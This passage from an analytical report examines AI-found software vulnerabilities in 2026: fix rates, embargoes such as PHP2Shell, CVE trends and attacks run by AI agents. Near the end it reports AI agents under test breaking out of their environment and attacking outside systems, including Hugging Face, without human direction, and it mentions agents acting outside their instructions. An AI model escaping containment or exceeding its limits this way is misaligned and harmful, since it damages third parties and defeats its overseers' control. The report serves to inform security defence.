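| Programme | How reports arrive | Period or date | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
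|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service | Built into the project's own work | 2021, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero | Curated | 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Curated | October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Curated | February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, an automatic tester for the Linux kernel | Bulk | 2019–2023, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
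| Patch the Planet, run by the security firm Trail of Bits | Bulk | November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after outside review | Bulk | November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW, an AI agent on HackerOne | Bulk | June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of curated reports but only 5% to 26% of bulk reports. The 26% figure is for syzbot, whose results date from before language models were finding many vulnerabilities. Even then, kernel developers left about three-quarters of its reports unfixed after 90 days. Part of the bottleneck in fixing bugs therefore predates AI-generated reports, but AI has brought it to many more projects.

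False reports do not explain why so few reports led to fixes. The companies that received XBOW's reports had closed 886 of them and judged 72% of those genuine, yet only 12% of all XBOW's reports had led to a fix. Outside firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they had assessed by May 2026.

Anthropic's totals show how far repair lags behind discovery. In April it said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. By 2 November it had sent maintainers 5,087 reports through both routes, and they had fixed 629, or about 12%. The April and November figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts what the model found and the second counts what Anthropic reported. Maintainers may also have received many of the unfixed reports only recently.

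The table is a poor ranking of the programmes, partly because its figures cover different periods. Those for OSS-Fuzz and syzbot cover the first 90 days after a report. Most of the others include every report up to a certain date, so one sent the week before counts as unfixed if it has no fix yet. Lbath and colleagues also warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports. Many of Project Zero's reports go to large companies that have paid security teams and face its disclosure deadline. A volunteer who receives a minor report from an AI company has less help and less reason to hurry.

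The share of reports that get fixed also depends on which flaws the finders choose to report. Someone who can send only 87 reports will probably pick clear and important flaws, which maintainers would have fixed first however they were reported. If Big Sleep's operators sent 5,000 reports with the same care, the share fixed would almost certainly fall, because maintainers would run out of time.

Patch the Planet led to 506 fixes, more than the 469 from the three curated programmes together, although only a low share of its reports led to one. Somebody has had to read many of the other 1,612 reports, or will have to. Developers dealt with most of the almost 24,000 reports from OSS-Fuzz within 90 days, so a large number of reports does not by itself prevent fixes. Projects join OSS-Fuzz voluntarily, and each report comes with an input that triggers the bug, so nobody has to argue about whether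 the bug is real. Anthropic modelled OSS Scanner on this arrangement, but a project that asks for the scans can still have to sort vulnerabilities from other bugs by hand, as curl did with its 45 findings.

### Checking reports before sending them

People who use AI to find bugs can do some of the sorting before they report them. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026).

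That is about 16 or 17 reports per project. At 4 hours each, they would take the maintainer in the earlier example six or seven weeks. "Thousands" of raw findings means at least 2,000, or more than 330 per project. Reading those at half an hour each would have taken the same maintainer about 17 weeks, with no time left to fix anything.

Someone still has to check the reports. In this case two large companies did, but most people who run an AI tool on someone else's code have no obligation to check what it finds. Projects can try to require this, as GitHub's bounty programme now does by asking for a working proof of concept and evidence of real harm. A person who used AI to find a flaw may be able to use it to produce both, so this rule will exclude fewer reports as models improve. It would still spare maintainers the work of reproducing each flaw.

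Expert checking does not settle whether a bug is a vulnerability either. An engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week in June studying curl's code, in some form of cooperation with OpenAI, and listed 22 issues. As of Stenberg's 12 June newsletter, curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. The final decision often depends on how people use the software, which its maintainers usually know best.

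### Whether repair capacity now limits defence

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or disrupting bugonomics?* that the bottleneck has moved from finding vulnerabilities to repairing them. If they are right, better tools for finding flaws will do little for security unless projects can also fix more flaws.

More reports could even lead to fewer fixes, because the same people usually triage reports and repair the flaws. Suppose each report's 4 hours are split into 1 hour of triage and 3 of repair, and the maintainer triages everything before starting repairs. If 4 genuine reports arrive in a week, triage takes 4 hours and leaves 6, enough for 2 fixes. If 10 arrive, triage takes all 10 hours and the maintainer fixes nothing. A sensible maintainer would stop triaging early enough to fix something, but would then risk missing the worst flaw among the unread reports.

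The curl record and the fix rates for bulk reports support the argument. The main evidence against it comes from companies that scan their own code. Lbath and colleagues found that three vendors shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate. Stenberg's talk lists 127 security flaws that Chrome's developers fixed in spring 2026, up from 30, and at least 52 that Apple addressed, up from 20. Repair capacity can grow, at least in companies that can assign more engineers to repairs.

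These companies avoid much of the work that overwhelms curl's maintainers. Their engineers can discard a doubtful finding without explaining why to a stranger, and they receive the results of one scan instead of duplicate reports from several people. They also know what the code is for and control when the fix ships. Lbath and colleagues conclude that AI discovery seems to help most where the organisation that finds the flaw also fixes it.

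Lbath and colleagues note that the vendors' results count fixes shipped, not the vulnerabilities that remain, so a company could fix ten times as many flaws as before and still leave most of its vulnerabilities unfixed. Faster repair also creates more work for the people who install the updates, and in Verizon's data for 2025 they were already falling behind.

Small projects can scan their own code too. AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and the maintainers also use AI to review changes before accepting them. Reports kept coming because outsiders tried other tools and found flaws that earlier scans had missed. Most of the issues in curl's queue in early September came from Aisle, one of the companies whose earlier findings the team had worked through a year before.

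Repair capacity therefore limits defence most in projects where outsiders find the flaws and a few people have to fix them. Stenberg, whose project has paying customers, has asked more of curl's corporate users to help fund extra developers, but he does not expect many to do so. Most open-source maintainers have no paying customers, and a library with one unpaid maintainer could end up with a backlog like curl's from far fewer reports.

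## Disclosure cases: whether secrecy before a fix still works

A vulnerability report is usually under embargo while it waits in a maintainer's queue. The secrecy protects users only if few other people are likely to find the flaw in the meantime, and a longer queue gives others more time to find it.

Lbath and colleagues cite the estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of secret zero-days a year. It comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research institute. They had access to the records of a private group that built more than 200 exploits between 2002 and 2016.

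This sample is unusual because the group's members were specialists and the records cover flaws they thought worth turning into exploits, which were probably harder to find than most. Ablon and Bogart could also detect a rediscovery only if somebody made the flaw public, so they would have missed attackers who found it and kept quiet. Ordinary bug reports give a higher rate. In *Taking Stock*, also from 2017, Herr, Schneier and Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in software such as browsers and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% were found independently at least twice within a year.

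### How much rediscovery an embargo can tolerate

The table converts yearly rediscovery rates into the chance that an outsider finds a given flaw during an embargo, assuming the chance is the same every day. The 90% rate is hypothetical and shows what might happen if AI made rediscovery very common.

| Rediscovered within a year | Within 7 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
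| 20% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 90% | 4% | 43% |

Even frequent rediscovery does not make secrecy useless. Let q be the chance that an attacker finds the flaw during the embargo. If that happens, secrecy costs users A, the harm they could have avoided with a warning. If no attacker finds it, secrecy spares users B, the harm that attackers would have done after reading an early announcement. Secrecy is better on average when

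q × A < (1 − q) × B

Publishing at once is better only if A is more than about 70 times as large as B when q is 1.4%, or about 1.3 times as large when q is 43%. But A is often small, because users who are warned before a fix exists can do little except switch something off. The true q is also lower than the table suggests, since many of the people who rediscover flaws are researchers who report them. AI raises q, but it also raises B, because it helps attackers turn an early announcement into an exploit sooner.

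AI could raise q in two ways. First, if many people run similar models on the same code, they may find the same flaws at about the same time. Second, attackers may be able to start from public clues instead of searching from scratch. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argues that AI agents can turn such clues into working exploits, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Open-source projects produce many of these clues, including code changes and release notes, and GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox, described earlier, relied partly on them.

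A shorter embargo reduces both risks, but it cannot hide a fix that is already in public code. Madhavapeddy wants projects to write and release fixes faster.

### The PHP2Shell embargo

About 70% of websites whose programming language is known use PHP. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. PHP2Shell was one of several AI-discovered flaws in a month that some people called "Black October". Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted.

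| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | The security firm Calif and OpenAI each report the main flaw |
| 24 August | Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reports further ways to attack it |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 17 October | A decoy server run by Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers begin to circulate online |
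| 21 October, from about 02:00 | Amazon records more attempts |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software distributor, publishes the fix early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Coordinated release of the fixes |

The dates of the reports come from *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), published by the PHP Foundation, which pays several of the language's developers. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) dates OpenAI's report to 18 September, which would put the three finders within six weeks of one another. According to the foundation, whose account is clearer, all three found the same underlying flaw within two weeks.

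The finders had not all chosen PHP by chance, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it looks that similar tools lead people to the same flaw. Calif had begun auditing PHP on 30 July under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that the PHP Foundation had arranged for PHP to join. The foundation says OpenAI's report was independent of Calif's, but a programme that directs skilled people to the same code makes it more likely that two of them will find the same flaw in the same month.

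A PHP developer saw signs of the problem in 2024, before any of the three, while fixing something else, but nobody could find a way to exploit it. The security team drew up several possible fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many outside extensions. The team worked by consensus and could not agree on one, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the team's way of making decisions and its lack of resources. Secrecy made the delay easier, since no outsider knew enough to complain. After Calif showed that the flaw was exploitable, fixing it became the top priority.

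The embargo then held for about ten weeks. The developers needed the time because they publish source code, while most people get PHP from somebody else. Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation told Barnes (2026) in an interview, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that the fix had to pass through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and the makers of container images (ready-to-run software packages). The team also helped with backports to versions that PHP no longer supports. Makers of web firewalls such as Cloudflare prepared rules to block attacks on sites that did not update straight away.

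All these people had to know in advance that a serious flaw existed. Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, points out that every extra party makes a leak more likely. If 40 organisations each had a 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33%.

Word of the PHP flaw got out two days before the planned release of the fix. After the CVE numbers leaked, the developers announced that a fix was coming and moved its release up by a day, while distributors were still packaging it. Half an hour later, Calif accidentally posted a video of its exploit. Others began to guess where the flaw was. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of posts from that day, quotes unofficial advice to switch off a particular PHP setting until the fix came out, which the official advisory later recommended too.

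The leak also warned users. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could update. In the formula, A is larger for organisations that can do without a website for a day than for a hospital that cannot switch its systems off.

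### The dispute over the early release

Chainguard had received the fix under the embargo so it could prepare its container images. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he published the images more than six hours early because attackers were already using the flaws. The PHP Foundation objected that Chainguard had broken the embargo on its own authority, and said its team had found no working public exploit. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, also rejected Lorenc's justification.

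Amazon's records support part of Lorenc's case, because they show that somebody was trying exploits more than five hours before Chainguard acted. But it is unclear whether those exploits would have worked on real systems. Dusch checked several of the exploits that people were showing on social media and found that they worked only on a specially modified installation.

Publishing early protected Chainguard's customers, but it also gave attackers a fix to study before most other users could install it. Those six hours matter more now that a model can, at best, turn a fix into an exploit in about an hour. GreyNoise, a company that uses decoy servers to watch for attacks, first saw activity related to PHP2Shell 55 minutes after Chainguard's release. The activity came from a scanner that identified itself by name, so it does not show that anyone had built an attack from Chainguard's images.

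The official release set off far more attempted attacks than the leak did. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, counted thousands in the ten hours before the release, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and later millions. Few of the early attempts seem to have worked. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists about 209,000 attempts between 21 and 28 October. Two succeeded, both on the last day and from the same address. Many of GreyNoise's decoys may not have been vulnerable, so this success rate is weak evidence of how often attacks on real websites worked.

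According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, the mass hacking of websites that many people feared was largely averted. But on 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. Ten weeks of private work had not fully repaired PHP. In November its developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

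### Whether AI was involved

The finders used AI, but it is unclear how much it contributed. Whittaker credits Calif's working exploits to skilled researchers with some help from AI, and Dusch praised the people he worked with for using it as a tool while still thinking for themselves. A developer had noticed the underlying problem two years earlier but had not found a way to exploit it, so AI may have helped most with building the exploit.

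Nobody has established that the attackers used AI. The attempt on 17 October came through a commercial service that hides its users' locations. Amazon's researchers took this as a sign of a real attacker, but they could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw. Somebody inside the embargo may have leaked it or tested an exploit carelessly, or an outsider may have found it independently. A leak seems at least as likely as discovery with AI, because many organisations had been preparing the fix by then. The first attempts on Log4Shell may likewise have come from somebody testing a proof of concept.

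The best evidence that AI weakened this embargo is Lorenc's account, which Moussouris repeats. Lorenc says one of the finders told his team that news of a PHP flaw was coming, and the team used a frontier model to find the same flaws that night. Moussouris concludes that for skilled people a hint is as good as a disclosure. However, Lorenc was defending a disputed decision and his company was trusted with the fix, so his account is weaker evidence than a test by people without access to the fix. If the story is accurate, an attacker who heard the same remark could have found the flaws too.

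### Linux and curl give up some secrecy

The Linux kernel project treats bugs found with AI assistance as public, on the assumption that other people will probably find them with their own models too. Open reports also let finders see whether somebody has already reported a flaw, which would reduce the duplicates Torvalds complained about.

Copy Fail, which Lee found with help from an AI tool, shows how the rule might harm users. Under the rule, attackers could have read about the flaw nine days before it was fixed in the source code. If distributions had then needed another week to ship the fix, users would have spent about 16 days with a public flaw and no update. The flaw was actually reported privately, and most major distributions began shipping updates a day or so after it became widely known. Immediate public disclosure would have been better only if an attacker already knew about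 the flaw, or if public pressure had made everyone work much faster.

PHP2Shell would have been a harder case for the kernel rule, which suits projects that can fix flaws within days. The fix took ten weeks from Calif's report, and a public report on 11 August would have left most of the world's websites exposed throughout that time.

The use of AI is also a poor guide to how easily others will find a flaw. A model may point out an obvious mistake to anyone who asks, or help an expert with one step of a month's work. Almost all the reports that curl received in early 2026 showed signs of AI use. If the kernel's reports are similar, a rule written for a special case now applies to nearly all of them, unless finders leave out that they used AI.

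Curl's developers instead decide by severity, and since October they have wanted only serious flaws reported privately. They rarely rate a flaw "high", so most of curl's vulnerabilities would be public from the start. This is safer than the kernel's rule in one respect, because publishing a minor flaw early does little harm however many people read about it. Finders must judge the severity before reporting, but in Stenberg's experience they rarely understate it.

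Projects can still misjudge how serious a flaw is when nobody yet knows how to exploit it. In 2024, PHP's developers knew of no way to exploit the flaw in their software, and similar reasoning might have led them to discuss it publicly. In Anthropic's Windows experiment, Mythos Preview built an exploit for a flaw that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. As models get better at building exploits, projects may have to treat more apparently minor flaws as serious.

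### Fixes that never reach a release

Some flaws stay open because maintainers fix them in the main source code but forget to copy the fix into the version people install. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, calls these missing fixes "backport gaps". He said in an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, that he had found them in many well-known projects. In these cases, the release delay in the patch gap starts when the main source code is fixed and may never end.

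Nisimi says the maintainers usually know they are fixing a vulnerability. Many of the code changes name the public advisory, which is how he found the most serious cases. But copying a fix into older versions is largely manual work, because only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Small teams tend to spend their time on new features. Some had set up a label to mark fixes for copying, but either they never used it or the automation behind it did not work.

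By his own running count, his automated scans have turned up thousands of cases, though some may be harmless or mistaken. Even a small share of real ones would matter, because a user who reads the advisory and installs the newest release may wrongly believe that the flaw is gone. Afonso and colleagues confirmed two such false assurances among JavaScript packages, although they did not trace the cause to missing backports.

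No embargo can help here, since the fix is already public. Bressers says searching for missing backports used to be very hard and is now very easy. Attackers can run this search across thousands of projects, but so can maintainers, and a project that found and added its missing backports before every release would no longer turn up in attackers' searches. This is ordinary maintenance, and it doesn't get done because nobody has the time.

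### Old leaks and faster readers

Moussouris subtitled her account of PHP2Shell "Same As It Ever Was". She had helped to organise the response to a similar case in 2008, when the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Many companies had to release fixes together, and they wrote the fixes so that the changes would not immediately reveal the flaw. Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate in public. The secret came out after 13 days. Thomas Dullien, a researcher who had not been told the details, published a largely correct guess, and the security company Matasano then accidentally posted an explanation.

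PHP's embargo failed in much the same way. Somebody leaked the CVE numbers, Calif posted a video too early and Chainguard decided to act alone. None of this required AI. Independent discovery is not new either, since two parties separately found Heartbleed in 2014. It may have become more common, but PHP2Shell is only one case and cannot show how often it happens. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the 2017 studies with flaws found in 2026 and account for the larger number of people now searching the same code.

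The bigger change is that a secret now lasts less time once part of it is out. In 2008 the vendors could publish a disguised fix and expect users to have some time to install it. Vendors could hardly count on 13 days now, because agents such as Codex can usually find a flaw within hours by comparing compiled programs, as they did in the CyberBinGym experiment. Embargoes can still protect users before a fix exists, as PHP's did for most of its ten weeks, but once any distributor publishes the fix, the others may have only hours to follow. PHP's developers depend on dozens of other organisations to release a fix at the same time, whereas a company that makes and updates its own browser can release one to everyone at once.

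## Public records of 2026: what has changed in vulnerabilities and attacks, and what has not

If attackers were using AI models the way researchers have, attacks should now begin sooner after a flaw becomes public. Lbath and colleagues looked for this in public records and did not find it, but they did find large changes in the number and severity of reported flaws.

The study drew seven expected consequences of AI for software security from 503 statements by AI companies, maintainers, government agencies and researchers, and checked each against the records. Its main source was the CVE list as of 31 October 2026, with 304,028 records published since 2018. To measure the time to fix, it used Chrome's bug tracker and a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to software vendors. To measure the time to attack, it used CISA's Known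 Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue and three public collections of exploit code.

| Measure | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 (2025) | 89,749 |
| Share rated high or critical | 46% (2025) | 56% (July to October) |
| Finders credited, January to October | 3,987 (2025) | 10,326 |
| Median time from report to fix, Zero Day Initiative | 96 to 119 days in every year since 2016 | In the same range |
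| Median time from CVE record to KEV listing | 2 to 5 days in every year since 2022 | In the same range, for records up to mid-July |
| Median time from CVE record to public exploit code | 1 to 2 days (2020 to 2025) | 5 days |

### More flaws, and more serious ones

The number of new vulnerability records rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. The rise means people are finding and reporting more flaws, many of which had been in the software for years.

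Some of the growth in CVE records may come from changes in who issues CVE numbers. Six issuers account for two-thirds of the growth: GitHub, Oracle, Microsoft, Chrome, the Linux kernel and VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws and has deliberately begun issuing more CVE numbers. But records increased for every type of vulnerability and at about two-thirds of the largest issuers, so changes in who issues the numbers cannot explain most of the growth.

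2,290 of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, up from 268 in all of 2025. That rise accounts for about 4% of the increase in total records. The true share is certainly higher, because most records list no tool.

Software makers seem to have gained most from the new tools. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own products as a year earlier, whereas annual growth between 2019 and 2025 had never exceeded a factor of 1.3. Records from outsiders such as bug bounty programmes grew by a factor of 1.6. The share of credits going to finders with no earlier credit also rose, from 51% in 2025 to 70% in 2026, after falling for years.

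A vulnerability record counts as high or critical if its severity score is at least 7 out of 10. With the mix of issuers held constant, the share of records at that level rose from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in July to October 2026. The share was already rising by four points a year, so about seven of the last eleven points are above the earlier trend. Records that credit an AI system were about as severe as other records from the same issuers.

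Attackers may never use a severe flaw. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026), a newsletter from the network company's security researchers, counted about 3,700 flaws with severity scores of 9 or higher in the first half of 2026. EPSS, a widely used forecasting system, put the chance of exploitation below 5% for 95% of them and at 50% or more for only 32. Of those 32, 25 were already in the KEV catalogue.

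Reports of old flaws also increased. Lbath and colleagues dated flaws by the release that introduced them. In July to October 2026, monthly reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent as in 2025, depending on the type of software. Most of that increase followed the overall rise in reports, but the share of old flaws among those with a known age also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. The age is known for most Linux kernel records but only 2% to 3% of the others, so the finding is much firmer for the kernel than for software in general.

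### Fixes took about as long as before

The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the median time to a fix has stayed just under that deadline for a decade. Vendors may be timing their fixes to the deadline, in which case the median would hardly move until they could no longer meet it. The median for the latest quarter is 148 days, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases, too few to show that vendors have started to fall behind.

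Chrome's developers may have become slightly faster at fixing bugs reported by outsiders. The median time to a fix was 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI system as the finder, they took 16 to 26 days, perhaps because those reports are clearer or come from finders the developers already trust.

Both medians cover only fixed flaws. They exclude reports still waiting in maintainers' queues, which were the large majority of reports in the bulk programmes described earlier. The steady figures therefore describe vendors with security staff much better than they describe volunteers.

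### Why one average is negative and another has not moved

The best-known evidence that attacks are getting faster comes from Mandiant, now part of Google. Mandiant's figure for the mean time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. But VulnCheck finds little change in the share of exploited flaws that attackers were already using by the day of disclosure. That share was 23.6% in 2024 and 29.0% in 2025 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*), and 23.4% in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).

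These figures measure different things:

| Series | Clock starts | Clock stops | Summary used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Release of the fix | First observed attack | Mean |
| Lbath and colleagues, using CISA's catalogue | CVE record | KEV listing | Median of flaws listed within 90 days |
| VulnCheck | CVE record | Earliest evidence of an attack | Median of all exploited flaws, and share attacked by the first day |

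The mean time to attack can change a lot even if most attacks happen no faster than before. The next table shows how, using ten invented flaws.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Three zero-days | Attacked 30 days before the fix | Attacked 30 days before the fix |
| Six other flaws | Attacked 5 days after the fix | Attacked 5 days after the fix |
| One last flaw | Attacked 690 days after the fix | Attacked 5 days after the fix |
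| Mean | 63 days | −5.5 days |
| Median | 5 days | 5 days |
| Share attacked before the fix | 30% | 30% |

In this example, one slow case accounts for the whole fall in the mean. Mandiant's real data surely changed in other ways too, but the example shows that its falling mean, CISA's steady median and VulnCheck's steady share could all be correct.

We also can't learn much from a mean below zero about how quickly attackers turn fixes into exploits. An attacker who works from a released fix can't attack before its release, so that attacker's time can't fall below zero, however quickly they write the exploit. A negative mean must come from zero-days, or from open-source flaws like Log4Shell, where attackers may have read the fix in the source code before it was released. Zero-days still matter a great deal. According to VulnCheck's *Real World Exploit Report* (2026), 56.4% of the 2025 flaws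 used in ransomware attacks were first noticed because attackers were already using them. Installing updates faster would not have stopped the earliest of those attacks.

Most of the decline Mandiant reported also came too early for AI to have caused it. Of the 70-day fall, 58 days came by 2023, before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software. AI may have contributed to the remaining 12 days, which came by 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

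VulnCheck's figures seem to conflict on whether attacks are getting faster. The share of flaws attacked by the first day fell in early 2026, which suggests slower attacks, but the median time from CVE record to first known attack also fell, from 120 days to 80. The breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) helps to explain this. It covers 884 flaws first known to be exploited in 2025 and 495 in the first half of 2026.

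| First evidence of an attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of the CVE record | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year later | 36% | 30% |

Attackers had used about 38% of the flaws by day 31 in 2025 and about 39% in 2026. The median fell because fewer of the remaining flaws were more than a year old when attackers first used them. The typical time also depends on which average is used and which flaws are included. The mean for the 2026 flaws is about a year, using the midpoint of each range and counting everything over four years as exactly four. Among flaws attacked within 31 days, the median is zero or less.

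One row does point towards faster attacks. The number of flaws first attacked 1 to 31 days after their record was published rose from an average of 40 per half-year in 2025 to 75 in the first half of 2026. Exploits written quickly from published fixes would appear in this group. Some of the rise may instead come from issuers publishing records sooner, which would move flaws from the first row to the second without any change in the attacks. The first row shrank by about 12 flaws per half-year, which could account for roughly a third of the rise. Garrity describes early exploitation as steady because he counts everything up to day 31 together, and that total has stayed near 200 per half-year since 2024. Half a year of data is too little to show whether the shift within the total will last.

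More exploit code is being published, but it is not appearing sooner. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, and they covered 16.5% more flaws than a year earlier. Much of the growth was AI-written code, some of which did not work. The number of published exploits is therefore a poor measure of what attackers can do, and it may become less reliable.

### Many more flaws, slightly more exploited ones

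The number of exploited flaws has grown far more slowly than the number of published ones. Garrity counted 10% more newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while CVE records grew by 45%. Newly exploited flaws fell from 2.7% of new records in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026. Cisco Talos found that KEV entries grew by 13% and CVE records by 49% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

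Garrity found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI helped to find, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. Most of the AI-assisted finds came from researchers who reported them and waited for a fix, which probably explains why the rate is no higher. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to tell anyone, so it would appear in the records as an ordinary zero-day, if at all.

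Attackers also still exploit many older flaws. Halfway through 2026, 46% of the exploited flaws that Cisco Talos was tracking dated from 2025 or earlier. A criminal who can get into a company through a two-year-old flaw gains little from building an exploit for a new one.

### Attacks known to have used AI agents

By late 2026, AI agents had carried out much of several well-documented attacks. Lbath and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic in November 2025, on an espionage campaign, and from Google in May 2026. They also cite the security company Gambit, which reported in September that agents had broken into hundreds of online retailers for about $25 per target.

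EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) summarises later cases from CrowdStrike, Google and Mandiant. In the largest, a group that CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA and links to China attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. It used ARTEX, a program that directs AI agents, with the Chinese model DeepSeek and a second commercial model. One human operator oversaw agents working on several targets at once. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity at nine of the organisations after the initial attack.

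Google and Mandiant found attackers using ARTEX and two similar programs in cases dating from late August. These AI agents moved through victims' networks, exploited databases and prepared data for theft. The exploit experiments left out these steps, so attackers are using AI for more than writing exploits faster. The security company TrendAI examined a separate campaign that used 44 AI agents against Japanese targets, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

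In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited previously unknown flaws without human direction. Hugging Face and the evaluation group METR confirmed this. Lbath and colleagues note similar events with models from Anthropic and Meta. These incidents show that an agent can carry out a whole attack on real systems, but not how often criminals use agents this way.

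None of these records measures the share of attacks that involve AI. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents. Victims can usually see which commands an intruder ran, but may be unable to tell whether a person or a model chose them.

### October 2026

The phrase "Black October" has more than one meaning. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, traces it to a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, including PHP2Shell and two flaws in GitLab. Others use it for a wave of break-ins, and Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, also includes AI agents that acted outside their instructions. A run of alarming disclosures does not necessarily mean that many attacks succeeded, so the evidence for each should be assessed separately.

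*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a software developer's account of one week's disclosures, lists problems in eight products or organisations. AI's role in them varied. Researchers had used frontier models on PHP2Shell, whereas a batch of Linux flaws became public because somebody posted them in the wrong group chat.

Patching GitLab went wrong in a familiar way in October 2026. Companies run this software on their own servers to store and review source code, and two flaws found in it that month had the maximum severity score of 10. The second had been present in 12 years of releases, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). Administrators who had installed the 12 October fixes had to update again, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update*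 (2026).

An attacker used the other flaw against Alpine Linux, a Linux distribution that runs its own GitLab server. Alpine had upgraded GitLab, but the flaw was in Ruby, the programming language GitLab depends on, and Alpine's copy still lacked the fix, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026). That article describes an attempt, after which Alpine rebuilt the server, while Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, says the hackers exploited the flaw. Either way, people who maintain an operating system for others had installed an urgent update and still missed a dependency, much as Equifax's administrators missed a website in 2017.

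The best evidence of a rise in break-ins is a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, published in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most of the firms reported sharp increases in October, though some did not:

| Firm | Change in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks | October 2025 |
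| Cisco | More than twice as many incidents | 2026 average |
| Kroll | 72% more incidents | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | 60% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | 41% more incidents, but no more severe ones | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | No change | October 2025 |

Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance the same day.

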